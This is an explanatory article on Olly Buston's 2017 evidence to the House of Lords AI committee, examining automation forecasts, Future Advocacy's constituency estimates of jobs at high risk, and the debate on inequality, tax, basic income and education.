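# Olly Buston's 2017 evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence

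## The inquiry, the witness and the two pieces of evidence

Olly Buston, chief executive of the think tank Future Advocacy, gave evidence in 2017 to an inquiry by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AI). Future Advocacy sent a written submission (reference AIC0121), and Buston answered questions in person alongside two professors on 14 November 2017. At the hearing he spoke mainly about how many jobs machines might take over, in which parts of the country, and what the government should do about it. The inquiry ended with the committee's report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, published on 16 April 2018.

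### The committee and its inquiry

A select committee is a group of members of one House of Parliament who investigate a subject, take evidence and publish recommendations. The government responds to the recommendations but need not follow them. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, appointed this committee on 29 June 2017 to look into what advances in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society. The committee had to report by 31 March 2018.

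The committee had thirteen members, from several parties and some with no party affiliation. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it. The others were Baronesses Bakewell, Grender and Rock, the Bishop of Oxford, Viscount Ridley, and Lords Giddens, Hollick, Holmes of Richmond, Levene of Portsoken, Puttnam, St John of Bletso and Swinfen. Giddens, a sociologist, and Ridley, a science writer, both pressed the witnesses at Buston's hearing. A clerk, a policy analyst and a committee assistant staffed the inquiry. Dr Mateja Jamnik was its specialist adviser, and Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London, researched the history of British government policy on AI for the inquiry.

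The committee took its working definition of AI from the government: "Technologies with the ability to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence". It added that AI systems now usually have some capacity to learn or adapt. Unless it said otherwise, the committee meant "narrow" AI, which performs specific tasks, not a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

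The inquiry opened to the public on 19 July 2017. In the committee's *Call for evidence* (2017), the members put eleven questions to anyone who wished to reply, and they asked for practical examples and "pragmatic solutions". Five of the eleven cover most of the ground that Buston went over in November:

- how best to prepare the general public for wider use of AI, with comment invited on jobs, education, retraining and "more significant social policy changes" (question 3)
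- who gains most and least from AI and data, and how to mitigate the disparities (question 4)
- whether and how to improve public understanding of AI (question 5)
- what to do about the data monopolies of some large corporations, and how to manage and safeguard data for the public good (question 7)
- what role the government should take, and whether to regulate (question 10).

The remaining questions covered the state of the technology, the excitement around it, the sectors likely to benefit, ethics, opaque or "black box" systems, and lessons from abroad.

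The committee received 223 pieces of written evidence and, between October and December 2017, heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. Members visited the AI company DeepMind in London, Microsoft's research laboratory and two start-ups in Cambridge, and a BBC technology team. They also met smaller companies at the trade body techUK, had a private briefing from the National Cyber Security Centre, and took a lesson in programming a neural network, the kind of software behind most recent progress in AI.

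Future Advocacy's submission was one of 223, and Buston was one of 57 witnesses. The committee also asked every respondent about jobs, retraining and inequality, so a passage in the 2018 report that resembles something Buston said did not necessarily come from him.

### Future Advocacy and Olly Buston

In the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, Buston describes Future Advocacy as a think tank that focuses on "maximising the opportunities and minimising the risks" of AI, in the UK and around the world. Biographical notes from the same period also call it a consultancy, and its interests were wider than AI. *Olly Buston*, a profile from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes its field as "some of the greatest challenges faced by humanity in the 21st Century".

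Buston came to AI from campaigning. According to ITU, he had been a director of ONE, the anti-poverty campaign, for seven years, had run the anti-slavery movement Walk Free, had been an executive director of the Labour Party, and had led Oxfam International's global education campaign from Washington DC. Board Agenda's *Olly Buston*, a contributor's page on a business website, adds that he founded Future Advocacy, was Europe director at ONE, and was a key architect of the Make Poverty History campaign. Neither profile lists a research post in economics or computer science. At the hearing he relied on forecasts by academics, accountancy firms and consultants for the general picture, and presented Future Advocacy's work as extending theirs to the local level.

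Buston later returned to other causes. According to *Olly Buston, Chief Executive, Future Advocacy*, an undated National Farmers' Union profile, he has led policy and government relations for the chef Jamie Oliver for seven years, including campaigns on food standards and junk food advertising. The profile describes Future Advocacy as an advocacy, campaigning and communications agency.

Future Advocacy had been working on AI for about a year before the inquiry began hearing witnesses. In 2016 it published "An Intelligent Future?", a report by Buston on how governments could maximise the opportunities and minimise the risks of AI. That December, Board Agenda published his article on the benefits and risks of AI for business and public services. Future Advocacy also ran an annual poll on public attitudes to AI.

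The 2016 report is relevant to Buston's evidence mostly because of its framing. Its stated purpose is almost word for word the one he gave the committee as Future Advocacy's own, and he judged the government's record under the same two headings, opportunities and risks. He did not mention the report at the hearing. Instead, he used Future Advocacy's latest poll and its October 2017 study, "The impact of AI in UK constituencies: Where will automation hit hardest?" (the constituency report), which estimated the share of jobs at high risk of automation in each parliamentary constituency. Jobs at "high risk" are those that forecasters think machines could probably do by a given date, which does not mean that the jobs will disappear.

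### The written evidence, AIC0121

All submissions to the committee were due by 6 September 2017. They were to be no longer than six sides of A4, with numbered paragraphs, a date, the author's name and a note of whether the author wrote as an individual or for an organisation. Nobody had to answer all eleven questions. Submissions became the committee's property, and the committee decided which to accept as evidence. Accepted submissions received a number and went on the public record, but acceptance did not mean that the members agreed with them.

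The written evidence was published in stages. The House of Lords' autumn 2017 notice, *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*, reports 207 pieces so far, from contributors including Microsoft, IBM, the Royal Society, the Information Commissioner's Office and the governments of Canada and Japan. The trade publication AI Business dated the release to 11 October in *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017). The committee published its *Written evidence volume* (2018) on 18 April, two days after the final report.

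The account of AIC0121 here relies on the committee's final report, which cites submissions by number and quotes from some of them. Its footnotes cite written evidence by the contributor's name and an AIC number, so AIC0121 refers to Future Advocacy as an organisation. They cite oral evidence by the letter Q, the question number and usually the speaker's name.

If Future Advocacy met the deadline, it finished the written submission about six weeks before the constituency report came out, and before the government had the results of its own AI review. Buston could draw on both when he appeared in person.

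### The hearing of 14 November 2017

The session was the eleventh of the 22. All thirteen members attended except Baroness Bakewell and Lord Puttnam. Buston gave evidence alongside Professor Dame Henrietta Moore and Professor Richard Susskind. Moore was director of the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London, which studies how human societies might flourish in future. Susskind, who wrote a doctorate on AI and law in the 1980s, advised the Lord Chief Justice on technology and had written *The Future of the Professions* with his son Daniel.

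Lord Clement-Jones began, as he did at other sessions, by reading out the rules. The public could attend or watch a live webcast. Witnesses would receive a verbatim transcript a few days later to check for accuracy, and could send further written evidence to clarify or add to their answers. Buston would have had some time to prepare, because the committee told its witnesses which topics were likely to come up.

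The transcript numbers the main questions, and each number covers the answers and follow-up questions as well.

| Question | Asked by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Q95 | Lord Clement-Jones | Introductions |
| Q96 | Lord Clement-Jones | How AI affects work now and over the next 10 to 15 years |
| Q97 | Lord Levene | How robust predictions of job losses and job creation are |
| Q98 | The Bishop of Oxford | Unequal effects, and how to prepare for disruption |
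| Q99 | Viscount Ridley | What slows companies down in adopting AI |
| Q100 | Lord Giddens | Whether the government should plan now, and how |
| Q101 | Lord Swinfen | Whether schools prepare young people for AI |
| Q102 | Baroness Grender | What the public needs to know about jobs and skills |
| Q103 | Lord St John | Payment for personal data, and its safety |
| Q104 | Lord Holmes | One recommendation for the committee to make |

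Baroness Grender told the witnesses at the inquiry's last session that the committee had put Lord Holmes's question to everyone.

Clement-Jones called on Buston first at Q96. He then asked Moore whether she accepted the method as valuable, and Susskind whether he recognised Future Advocacy's analysis, so the first part of the discussion started from Buston's figures on jobs. Both professors had reservations about forecasts of this kind, and Viscount Ridley doubted the premise that automation would harm employment this time when it had not done so before.

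There was little time to test anything in detail, as three witnesses shared nine substantive questions. On the first question, the chairman had to turn away the Bishop of Oxford, Lord Giddens and Baroness Grender, who all wanted to speak, and at the end he called the session "a bit of a gallop". Nobody went through the calculations behind the constituency figures with Buston. The members and his fellow witnesses challenged the general value of such forecasts and disputed what lesson to draw from history.

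### The Hall-Pesenti Review and the state of government policy

Buston spoke a month after the government had received advice on how to expand the country's AI industry. Ministers had identified AI as a major opportunity in a January 2017 consultation paper on industrial strategy, and in March they announced the review that produced this advice as part of their Digital Strategy. Professor Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the company BenevolentAI, led the review with a staff of civil servants. In a press release of 15 October 2017, the UK Government (2017) presented the review as the work of independent experts from industry and academia, with proposals to increase the use of AI "right across the economy".

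The Hall-Pesenti Review, as it became known, contains 18 recommendations for making the UK the best place in the world for businesses developing AI. They cover skills, the adoption of AI, the proper and secure use of data, and research capacity. For example, the UK Government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) says that government and industry should develop "data trusts", agreed frameworks for organisations to share data securely and to mutual benefit. It also says that the government should make sure publicly funded research projects publish their underlying data in machine-readable form.

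The committee heard from both authors, Hall at its first session and Pesenti towards the end. In between, it asked other witnesses for their views on the review, and Clement-Jones used his opening question on 14 November to invite the panel to refer to it.

The review set out how to speed up the growth of AI. The constituency report, which mapped the places where jobs looked most exposed to AI, had come out in the same week or just after. The local news site Deeside.com covered it on 18 October as a report published that week, in *Watch out Deeside the robots are coming and they're going to take your job!* (2017).

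In his answer to Q96, Buston said the government's report was "excellent in thinking about how to maximise the opportunities". But he said "too little has been done by government—or any political party, in fact" to think about the downsides and to support the people, families and regions they would affect most.

Buston complained that politicians, in opposition as well as in government, had commissioned work on the gains from AI but nothing comparable on the losses. He did not direct this at Hall and Pesenti, which would have been unfair, since ministers had asked them how to grow an industry and not how to look after people who lost their jobs. Later in the session he called himself "an absolute optimist" and urged heavy public investment in AI.

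The government replied to the review on 27 November, thirteen days after the hearing, in the Industrial Strategy White Paper (a White Paper sets out proposed government policy). The committee could therefore weigh Buston's complaint against a fuller statement of policy than was available when he spoke.

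## The forecasts, poll and industry examples he cited

Buston complained that politicians were neglecting the downsides of AI. To show why those downsides seemed large enough to matter, he cited forecasts of how many jobs machines could do, an opinion poll, and examples from particular industries.

### The national forecasts

At the hearing, Buston traced much of the research on automation to "the classic Frey and Osborne report", a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. He said that others, including the OECD and accountancy firms such as PwC, had since improved its method, partly by focusing more on tasks. He did not give the committee the headline figures from these studies, which differ widely.

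PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017) explains how the three studies differ. Frey and Osborne took a sample of occupations from a US government database and had machine-learning experts label each one as automatable or not. An algorithm then used the features of each occupation to estimate how likely it was to be automated. Everyone in an occupation received the same score. Frey and Osborne classed 47% of American jobs as "high risk", meaning a probability of 70% or more.

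Writing for the OECD in 2016, the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that machines replace tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title may do different work. They used an OECD survey of the work individuals do in more than 20 countries. Their task-based estimate for the United States was 9%.

PwC's Richard Berriman and John Hawksworth were surprised that two studies with similar starting points reached such different results. They reproduced the OECD result from the same survey, then added more data and built their own algorithm, which also took account of workers' education and training. They agreed that looking at tasks lowers the estimate somewhat, but concluded that the OECD economists' technique had wrongly pushed jobs towards the middle of the scale. This greatly affects the estimate because the cut-off is 70%, so a job scored at 69% is not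 counted.

| Study | What the researchers scored | UK jobs at high risk | US jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Whole occupations | about 35% | about 47% |
| OECD, 2016 | Tasks of individual workers | about 10% | about 9% |
| PwC, 2017 | Tasks, plus workers' characteristics | about 30% | about 38% |

All three forecasts look ahead to roughly the early 2030s and concern what machines will be technically able to do. PwC stressed that employers might not automate all these jobs, for economic, legal or regulatory reasons, and that new jobs elsewhere were likely to offset losses. It could not say whether total employment would rise or fall. A year later, PwC (2018) repeated the same caution and the figure of up to 30%, but gave the period as "over the next 20 years".

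The only national or international forecast Buston quoted came from the consultancy McKinsey. He told the committee that in 60% of occupations, existing technology could automate more than 30% of the tasks. This 30% is easy to confuse with PwC's, but it is a share of the tasks within an occupation. An occupation counts towards the 60% even if machines could do only slightly more than 30% of its tasks, which might leave a person doing the rest. The 60% is also a share of occupations, regardless of how many people work in them, and it doesn't account for future progress in technology.

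Buston added that he expected the process to accelerate, given how fast computing was improving and how much money was going into AI. As evidence, he quoted the heads of Google and IBM. IBM's head had said the firm was "betting the company" on AI. These remarks are good evidence of investment, but they do not help much in estimating how many people will lose work.

### How Future Advocacy produced its local figures

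Buston told the committee that between 20% and 40% of jobs in each constituency were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s. He was rounding the range in the constituency report, which Tech Monitor, a technology news site, gave as 22% to 39%. The political website Left Foot Forward put the lowest figure at 21.8%, in Edinburgh South.

Future Advocacy did not study the jobs in each constituency directly. Pick, Chowdhury and Buston (2020), in *Automation and Britain's New Political Landscape*, updated the constituency report with newer employment figures and set out the calculation:

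1. Take the number of employees in each industry in the constituency, from a survey of businesses by the Office for National Statistics (ONS).
2. Multiply each number by PwC's national high-risk percentage for that industry.
3. Add up the results, and divide by the total number of jobs in the constituency.

Accounts of the earlier work match this. IFLScience's *These areas of the UK are most at risk from job automation* describes the 2017 study as combining the local job mix with PwC's rates, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *The Impact of AI in Welsh Constituencies* (2018) describes Future Advocacy's Welsh analysis the same way.

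For example, an imaginary constituency might have 10,000 jobs in transport, where PwC's rate is 56%, 10,000 in retail, where it is 44%, and 30,000 in industries with an average rate of 25%. The jobs at high risk would then be 5,600 in transport, 4,400 in retail and 7,500 elsewhere. That makes 17,500, or 35% of the constituency's 50,000 jobs.

Constituencies' scores therefore differ only because their mixes of industries differ. A shop assistant's job in Cornwall counts the same as one in central Manchester, and a place scores highly if it has many jobs in transport, manufacturing or retail and few in education (8.5%) or health and social work (17%). The scores are a fair guide to where the industries PwC considered most at risk were located, but they add no information about how automatable the work in those places was.

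Pick and colleagues acknowledged this, and said that the mix of industries may not be the most important influence in some places. Their example was Japan, which has a broadly similar mix to the UK's but where PwC put only 21% of jobs at high risk. One reason was that people in Japanese shops spend more time on management tasks. If an industry's level of risk can differ between countries, it can presumably also differ between parts of the UK, such as Surrey and Sunderland. PwC also found that education was the main factor for individual workers, with 46% of those with GCSEs or less at high risk, compared with 12% of graduates. Future Advocacy's calculation accounts for education only to the extent that it varies between industries.

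The employment data also had gaps. The business survey left out farm work, the armed forces, and self-employed people not registered for VAT or payroll tax, who would include some drivers. It did not cover Northern Ireland, so the map showed 632 of the 650 constituencies.

The choice of national forecast mattered more than any of this. PwC's estimate for the UK was about three times the OECD's. If Future Advocacy had used the OECD's estimate, and the reduction had been even across industries, the range would have been roughly 7% to 13%. The ranking of places would have stayed the same, but it would have been much harder to call the findings "startling", as the think tank did.

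Some press coverage misstated what the figures meant. Left Foot Forward reported that between 20% and 40% of UK jobs were at high risk, presenting a range across places as a range for the whole country. The Week's headline, *Robots to replace one in five workers by 2030*, went further by presenting jobs at risk as jobs lost. A later witness to the Lords inquiry, Professor Peter McOwan, called the constituency figures his "favourite piece of data" and also described them as the percentage of jobs "to be lost". He thought the outcome would probably be less bad, because new jobs would open up.

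### Hayes and Harlington

Hayes and Harlington in west London, the seat of the shadow chancellor, John McDonnell, had the highest figure of any constituency. The Week gave it as 39.3% of 92,150 workers, or about 36,000 jobs. Buston raised this example at Question 97 and told the committee that it was "meaningless to stop there". The figure was high because Heathrow Airport is in the constituency, with warehousing, driving and similar jobs around it. Crawley, next to Gatwick, came second at 37.8%.

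The survey counts jobs where the employer is based, and the airport draws workers from elsewhere. Many of the 36,000 jobs would therefore belong to people who commute into Hayes and Harlington and are not McDonnell's constituents.

Buston told the members that going down to local level "introduces further uncertainty", because a constituency may have only 50,000 or so jobs and the samples are smaller. He said it was important to be "humble about the level of certainty". He was right to be cautious, though small samples were probably the lesser problem. Even a perfect count of the jobs at Heathrow would not show whether baggage handlers and warehouse staff there do work as automatable as the national average for their industry. His proposal to bring politicians together with the local companies that decide whom to hire and whether to use AI would have helped with this.

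The 2020 update is another reason not to rely heavily on a single constituency. Pick and colleagues applied the same PwC percentages to 2018 employment figures, and Heywood and Middleton, near Manchester, ranked highest at 39%.

### The poll

At Question 102, Baroness Grender said that people did not seem worried about AI and jobs, and asked who should be responsible for making them "worried, or knowledgeable". Buston replied that only 28% of people were worried about job losses in their area due to automation. The figure came from Future Advocacy's own poll, for which YouGov questioned 2,108 adults between 29 September and 2 October 2017.

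People answered very differently when asked separately about their own jobs. Tech Monitor reported that 7% were worried about losing their own job in this way. Workplace Insight (2017) broke this down into 2% very worried and 5% fairly worried. At a later session, Baroness Bakewell cited a YouGov survey, apparently the same one, in which 62% were not worried at all.

About four times as many people worried about jobs in their area as worried about their own. Both answers can be reasonable, since a nurse may feel secure and still expect the local warehouse to cut staff. Left Foot Forward described the 7% as a share of UK adults. If those adults included retired people and others without a job, the share of workers who were worried would have been somewhat higher.

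Buston concluded that the public were "either less worried or less aware" than the likely scale of change warranted. The poll shows that most people were not worried, but it cannot show that they were worrying too little. That depends on whether the forecasts were sound, and someone who had read the OECD study might have had good reason to be calm. The poll's 28% also cannot be compared with PwC's 30%, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of jobs.

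### Call centres, drivers, Accenture and lorries

Buston gave most of his industry examples at Question 100, when Lord Giddens asked whether it was too early for the government to plan. Buston thought that call centres employed about 1 million people, depending on how one counts. He expected change there to come suddenly. Call centres compete hard on cost, so once software is good enough, a firm that switched to it would put pressure on the rest. He did not say when this would happen and noted that there was "a great argument" about it.

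The calculation behind the constituency figures could not have shown this because it sorts jobs by industry. A person answering calls for a gas supplier, for example, may count as working in energy. Buston wanted more detailed research on particular sectors for the same reason he wanted it on particular places.

Driving was his other spoken example. PwC put 56% of jobs in transport and storage at high risk, more than in any other large industry, but Buston acknowledged "huge debate" about the timing. The written submission, AIC0121, referred to planned convoys of lorries on British roads. The leading lorry in such a convoy controls the speed and braking of those behind it by wireless link. The trials then planned would have kept a driver in every cab, so they would have been a step towards automating the job without removing any drivers. Pick and colleagues later added that short-haul trucking,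 which accounts for most of the jobs, is harder to automate than long-haul.

AIC0121 also mentioned the consultancy Accenture, which had automated 17,000 jobs. According to the 311 Institute's *Accenture automates 17,000 jobs without making anyone redundant*, the claim came from Richard Lumb, head of the company's financial services unit, and covered about eighteen months. The example suggests that a large employer could already automate office work on a considerable scale in 2017 without putting people out of work. But it was the company's own account, and it does not show whether Accenture hired fewer people afterwards.

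### Susskind's objection

In Question 97, Lord Levene asked how robust such predictions were. Richard Susskind answered first and said he found many of the predictions about job losses "entirely unreliable". He called much of the consulting firms' work "quasi-science" without deep theoretical foundations.

Susskind objected to the forecasters' method, which was to divide a job as people do it today into tasks and ask which of them a machine could perform. He thought this missed how technology usually changes work, which is by producing the same result in a different way. He had said earlier that patients want health, not surgeons for their own sake. Someone who studied a surgeon's tasks would ask whether a robot could make the incision, when the larger change might be a treatment that needs no incision. On this view, a task that looks safe because no machine can copy it may become unnecessary.

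The objection does not imply that fears about jobs are exaggerated. Susskind expected the 2020s to be a decade of "redeployment rather than unemployment", but thought that by the 2030s and 2040s there would be far less for people to do. If he was right, the task-based estimates could well be too low. He was also making a forecast, though he declined to put numbers on it and advised trying to shape the future rather than predict it.

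Moore largely agreed with Susskind and called the predictions "evidence light". She still thought the country should work with them because there was nothing better. She also praised Buston's work for its attention to specific places.

Buston conceded most of the point, saying that "we are feeling our way" and should "try and feel our way better". But he maintained that the narrower question of what would happen to existing jobs still mattered. He argued that a 55-year-old long-distance driver in Texas might not find a conversation about creating a new society very relevant, but would care a great deal about the future of his own job.

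That is a good defence of asking the question, but it doesn't answer Susskind's criticism of the numbers or address the possibility that the ranking of industries is also wrong. If technology can achieve the same results in new ways, the jobs most exposed may not be the ones that looked most routine in 2017, and a map based on PwC's percentages could then highlight the wrong places.

### The labour market in 2025 and 2026

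Some evidence on this has emerged since 2017, part of it from Frey himself. He told a House of Commons inquiry on 8 July 2026 that "we are not seeing much in terms of impact of AI on labour markets" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He made an exception for certain pockets, such as translation and coding. These are mostly tasks whose results are easy to check, and he thought that most other work would for some time need people to verify what AI produces. He expected outright automation in transport and logistics, but later.

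This is nearly the reverse of the order implied by PwC's percentages. Programming and translation belong to industries where PwC put only about a quarter of jobs at high risk, and many of the people who do this work are graduates, the group it thought safest. Transport, at the top of its list of large industries, has changed less so far. In a Lords exchange in April 2026, which Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, a minister also cited ONS analysis suggesting that administrative roles may change more. The effects may therefore not appear first in the constituencies that Future Advocacy coloured darkest.

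Frey also made a point very like Susskind's. Some studies count tasks and find that machines could do 75% of a job but not the remaining 25%. He said the question was then whether those remaining tasks "are needed to begin with". Factory owners reorganised the work before bringing in machinery, rather than replacing craftsmen with robots that copied their movements.

Call centres have partly changed in the way Buston described. Adam Cantwell-Corn, who gave the MPs a trade union perspective, said that British Gas was about to make 500 call-centre workers redundant, partly because customers were turning to AI chatbots. He said the remaining staff were taking the angriest and most difficult calls, and the company had refused to discuss their pay. The mechanism is the one Buston outlined, though these redundancies are at a single employer and he thought a million jobs could change suddenly.

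The evidence on drivers mostly comes from abroad. Cantwell-Corn told the committee that driverless cars had eliminated some jobs in the United States but had affected pay most, with the remaining drivers' takings down by around 10% in cities such as Seattle and Phoenix. London, where companies were beginning to introduce the cars, has about 100,000 private hire drivers. A forecast of jobs at high risk would not capture this kind of pay cut, because the drivers still have jobs. Moore had warned the Lords in 2017 that the quality of work deserved more attention than the number of jobs.

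Low adoption may partly explain the limited disruption. The Resolution Foundation's *Adopt, adapt and improve* (2022) argued that Britain's problem was low investment and weak productivity growth rather than too much automation. Buston himself had said at Question 99 that poor data and cheap labour could slow adoption.

None of this settles whether the forecasts were right, because they concern what machines will be able to do by the early 2030s. Driverless vehicles alone could make many more jobs automatable by then. Low job losses in 2026 are as consistent with PwC's 30% as with the OECD's 10%, because PwC never claimed that employers would automate every job they could.

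The number of new jobs is no easier to estimate. *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a set of projections published by the UK government, suggests that jobs directly involving AI could grow from 158,000 in 2024 to 3.9 million by 2035. It includes a warning that the scenario cannot fully capture recent developments in AI. Frey told MPs that there are not yet data to track several likely changes as they happen. One of his examples was accountancy work moving from the City of London to Manila once AI makes it easier to do. British statistics would show this as lost jobs, although people in Manila would still be doing the work.

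## His arguments on inequality, education, data and government

The forecasts Buston cited were about which existing jobs machines could do. Much of his other evidence was about who would lose out and how the government should respond, and for this he relied mainly on his own judgement. He did not estimate what his proposals would cost, and he described most of them in a sentence or two.

### Uneven harm, and the exchange with Viscount Ridley

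At Question 96, Buston said there was wide agreement that many jobs would go and that some groups would suffer much more than others, but much less agreement on whether new jobs would make up for the losses. His case on inequality therefore did not depend on total employment falling, because a country could keep as many jobs as before and still have towns where most of the change was for the worse.

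Viscount Ridley asked why this wave of automation should be any different from earlier ones. He listed "bloodcurdling warnings" going back to the threshing machine, including one from a commission that reported to President Johnson in the 1960s and one from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1949 that computers in factories could bring "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". Ridley said that automation had increased employment throughout this period.

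Susskind replied to him that people had moved into mental work when machines took over physical work, but he expected machines to take on many of the new jobs as well. He had found no new roles in which people would keep an advantage "in the very long run". Moore expected many new jobs over the next 20 years and thought the harder question was what the country would do with the extra wealth.

Buston said that fascism, communism and the Second World War were arguably, to some extent, the result of inequalities that the Industrial Revolution had created, because societies took a long time to share out the new wealth. Ridley interrupted to ask what had been fair about the eighteenth century. Buston replied that there had perhaps been an equilibrium, though an unfair one, which industrialisation "massively disrupted", but he said that he was not a historian of the period and that this might be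 "quite a weak answer".

He was right about that, because Buston had answered Ridley's question about employment with a point about politics. The Second World War also had too many other causes to be much use as evidence about machinery. Buston needed only to show that automation can harm particular places for years while the country as a whole does well. He didn't have to go as far as the war, or defend the eighteenth century.

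In its 2018 report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence summarised a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that the areas most exposed to robots had suffered "large and robust negative effects" on jobs and wages. The committee contrasted this with the economist David Autor's finding that automation had often made workers more productive and increased the demand for them. Both findings could be right, since an economy can gain overall while the areas with the most robots lose.

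The 2018 report also quotes more of Wiener's warning than Ridley did. Wiener feared the effect of computers combined with "the valuation of human beings on which our present factory system is ...". His prediction depended on how society treated workers, so it is closer to Buston's argument than Ridley's use of it suggested.

Buston said that many of the constituencies most at risk were in the north and the Midlands, which had already been through industrial decline. He suggested that the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump were partly reactions against automation, as much as against globalisation, but gave no evidence for this. The regional pattern was also less clear than he implied, because the two constituencies most at risk in his own study were next to Heathrow and Gatwick.

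The better reason to worry about the north is that places still recovering from one loss may struggle more to cope with another. The Bishop of Oxford, who had spent most of his life in Yorkshire among communities recovering from the decline of mining and steel, made a similar point at Question 98. He found this scenario the "most chilling and disturbing" the committee had heard.

Buston thought a "profoundly optimistic future" was possible, in which machines do more of the work and people have more time for the things that make them human. But he thought the "path of least resistance" was probably greater inequality and unemployment, with people losing their sense of purpose and communities being damaged. He believed avoiding this would take a huge political effort.

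### Tax, basic income and ownership

At Question 98, Buston explained why he expected inequality to grow. Capital had provided the buildings and equipment while labour did the work, but in future capital would do the work too, in the form of robots and software. More of the income from production would then go to the machines' owners, and less to people who live on wages.

This would be a problem for the tax system in two ways. First, the government relies heavily on income tax, so its revenue would fall if wages shrank, just as more people needed support. Buston called income tax the second-biggest source of revenue, but it is the biggest, which makes his point stronger. Second, he said the tax discourages hiring. An employer has to offer a wage that is worth having after tax, but pays no income tax on software that does the same job.

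He was less clear about what to tax instead. He mentioned Bill Gates's call for a robot tax, which he thought Gates had made slightly flippantly, to start a conversation. Buston said that counting robots and taxing them would be "a bit silly" because most automation is software. At Question 100 he asked the government to think about "different tax models", but did not name any.

He was more positive about a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without a means test or a duty to work. He said the idea "definitely has potential" and welcomed trials around the world, including in Fife, Scotland, although Fife was still studying whether a trial was feasible. But he said that people get much of their sense of purpose from work, and that a payment would not replace it.

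A pilot could help with this question, because researchers could see how people spend their time once they have a secure income. It would show much less about whether the country could afford the policy, since participants receive the money without anyone having to raise taxes across the whole economy to pay for it.

Moore wanted the government to have a new social contract in place while the changes were happening, rather than "pick up the pieces later". She complained that people call spending on infrastructure an investment and spending on social care a cost. She also asked who would own the robots, and raised the possibility of a local fund or a national sovereign wealth fund that would pay a dividend to people who neither design the machines nor profit from them directly. Such a fund would make the public a part-owner, which a tax-funded basic income would not. She did not say how the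 fund would get its share.

Susskind thought that a basic income and "a little bit of tax on a robot" did not begin to address the problem. He expected most of the value in the economy to come from data, software and hardware owned by a very small number of people and organisations. He considered how to redistribute that value one of the great economic and political questions of the time, but did not propose an answer.

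His objection is strong against a small robot tax but weaker against a basic income, because the effect of a basic income would depend on the size of the payment and who paid for it. Buston had also presented both as ideas to explore, and had himself dismissed the literal robot tax.

Susskind was more hopeful than Buston in one respect, because he thought AI could bring medical, legal and educational services to people who cannot easily get them now. Access to expertise could therefore become more equal even as wealth became more unequal.

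### Regional support, investment and foreign talent

Lord Giddens asked at Question 100 whether it was too early for the government to plan. Buston said it was "definitely not too early" and proposed starting with research on which regions and sectors would be hit hardest. If that gave a better picture, he said, the government should develop regional strategies that combined investment, financial support and psychological support for people who might lose their jobs. When Clement-Jones asked whether the government should act now, Buston said it should do the research and run pilots of basic income and new taxes.

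This order makes sense when the forecasts are uncertain, because if they are wrong, research and pilots would waste much less money than a large spending programme aimed at the wrong towns. Psychological support is less common in industrial policy, but it follows from his view that people who lose their jobs lose more than their wages.

The research could take too long. Buston himself expected change in call centres to come suddenly. The 2018 report quotes written evidence from Contact Centre Systems Ltd, a company with experience in that industry, which expected the number of people needed to deal with customers to fall by around 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025. On this forecast, ministers would have had little more than two years to finish the research, run the pilots and have support ready in the affected towns.

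Buston also wanted the government to speed up AI development. At Question 99 he said it should invest heavily through its industrial strategy, "pouring fuel on the fire" of Britain's computer scientists and technology companies. He saw potential for large economic gains and better health and education services.

He did not discuss the risk that investment in better and cheaper AI could bring forward the job losses he was worried about. Susskind had offered a possible answer at Question 96, saying that if Britain did not build systems to replace conventional work, others would. British workers might then lose their jobs to foreign software, and the country would have no industry of its own to tax. This is a reason to invest, but the regional support would have to be ready sooner.

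Buston added that British universities and companies needed to keep attracting the best people from abroad, which he called "a Brexit point". Ridley, crediting an earlier remark by Susskind, asked whether leaving the EU might help by making it easier to admit talented technologists from the rest of the world and to cut regulation. Susskind replied that he had only been trying to offer some kind of rationalisation. His overriding view was that most ministers were preoccupied with leaving the EU when they should have been concentrating on technology, and that it was "the worst possible time to be considering a demerger".

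Buston argued only that skilled people should be able to come to the UK, which an open immigration policy could achieve inside or outside the EU.

### Schools and retraining

At Question 101, Lord Swinfen asked whether the education system would prepare young people for a world dominated by AI. "The answer is definitely no", Buston said. He wanted a White Paper on education, and at Question 104 he made this his own addition to the other witnesses' recommendations. It would cover:

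- science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) in the short term, with encouragement for girls, because the technology sector was "very male-skewed"
- creativity and interpersonal skills, to prepare people for the jobs of the future
- ways of learning that make people more resilient and better able to direct their own learning, since he expected their working lives to be volatile.

Buston described the call for more STEM as a knee-jerk response that was correct "at one level". He thought people would keep jobs needing creativity, empathy, interpersonal skills or a high level of dexterity the longest. He wanted schools to start teaching creativity early, because he thought it very hard to teach to a 44-year-old and pretty hard to teach to a secondary school pupil.

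Other witnesses questioned both parts of this. Professor David Edgerton, a historian of technology who appeared at the inquiry's last session, said Britain had arguably trained too many scientists and engineers for the jobs available, since so many went to work in the City. Carl Frey told MPs in 2026 that coding was one of the few kinds of work AI had already affected, which is another reason for caution about treating technical skills as a safe choice.

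Susskind doubted that empathy would be safe either. He had told Baroness Grender at Question 97 that machines were already better than people at telling a genuine smile from a fake one. He did not think a machine would feel what a nurse or therapist feels, but it might still respond appropriately. He gave the example of a Japanese hospital, short of nurses, where a robot in each room could detect that a patient was agitated and play comforting music. If patients accept such help, some caring work may be less secure than Buston supposed. Even so, Susskind agreed that universities should emphasise interpersonal skills if people believed these were distinctively human.

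He also wanted schools to use AI for personalised and simulated lessons. Moore wanted people to return to education several times, and thought schools and universities should prepare students to do several jobs at once.

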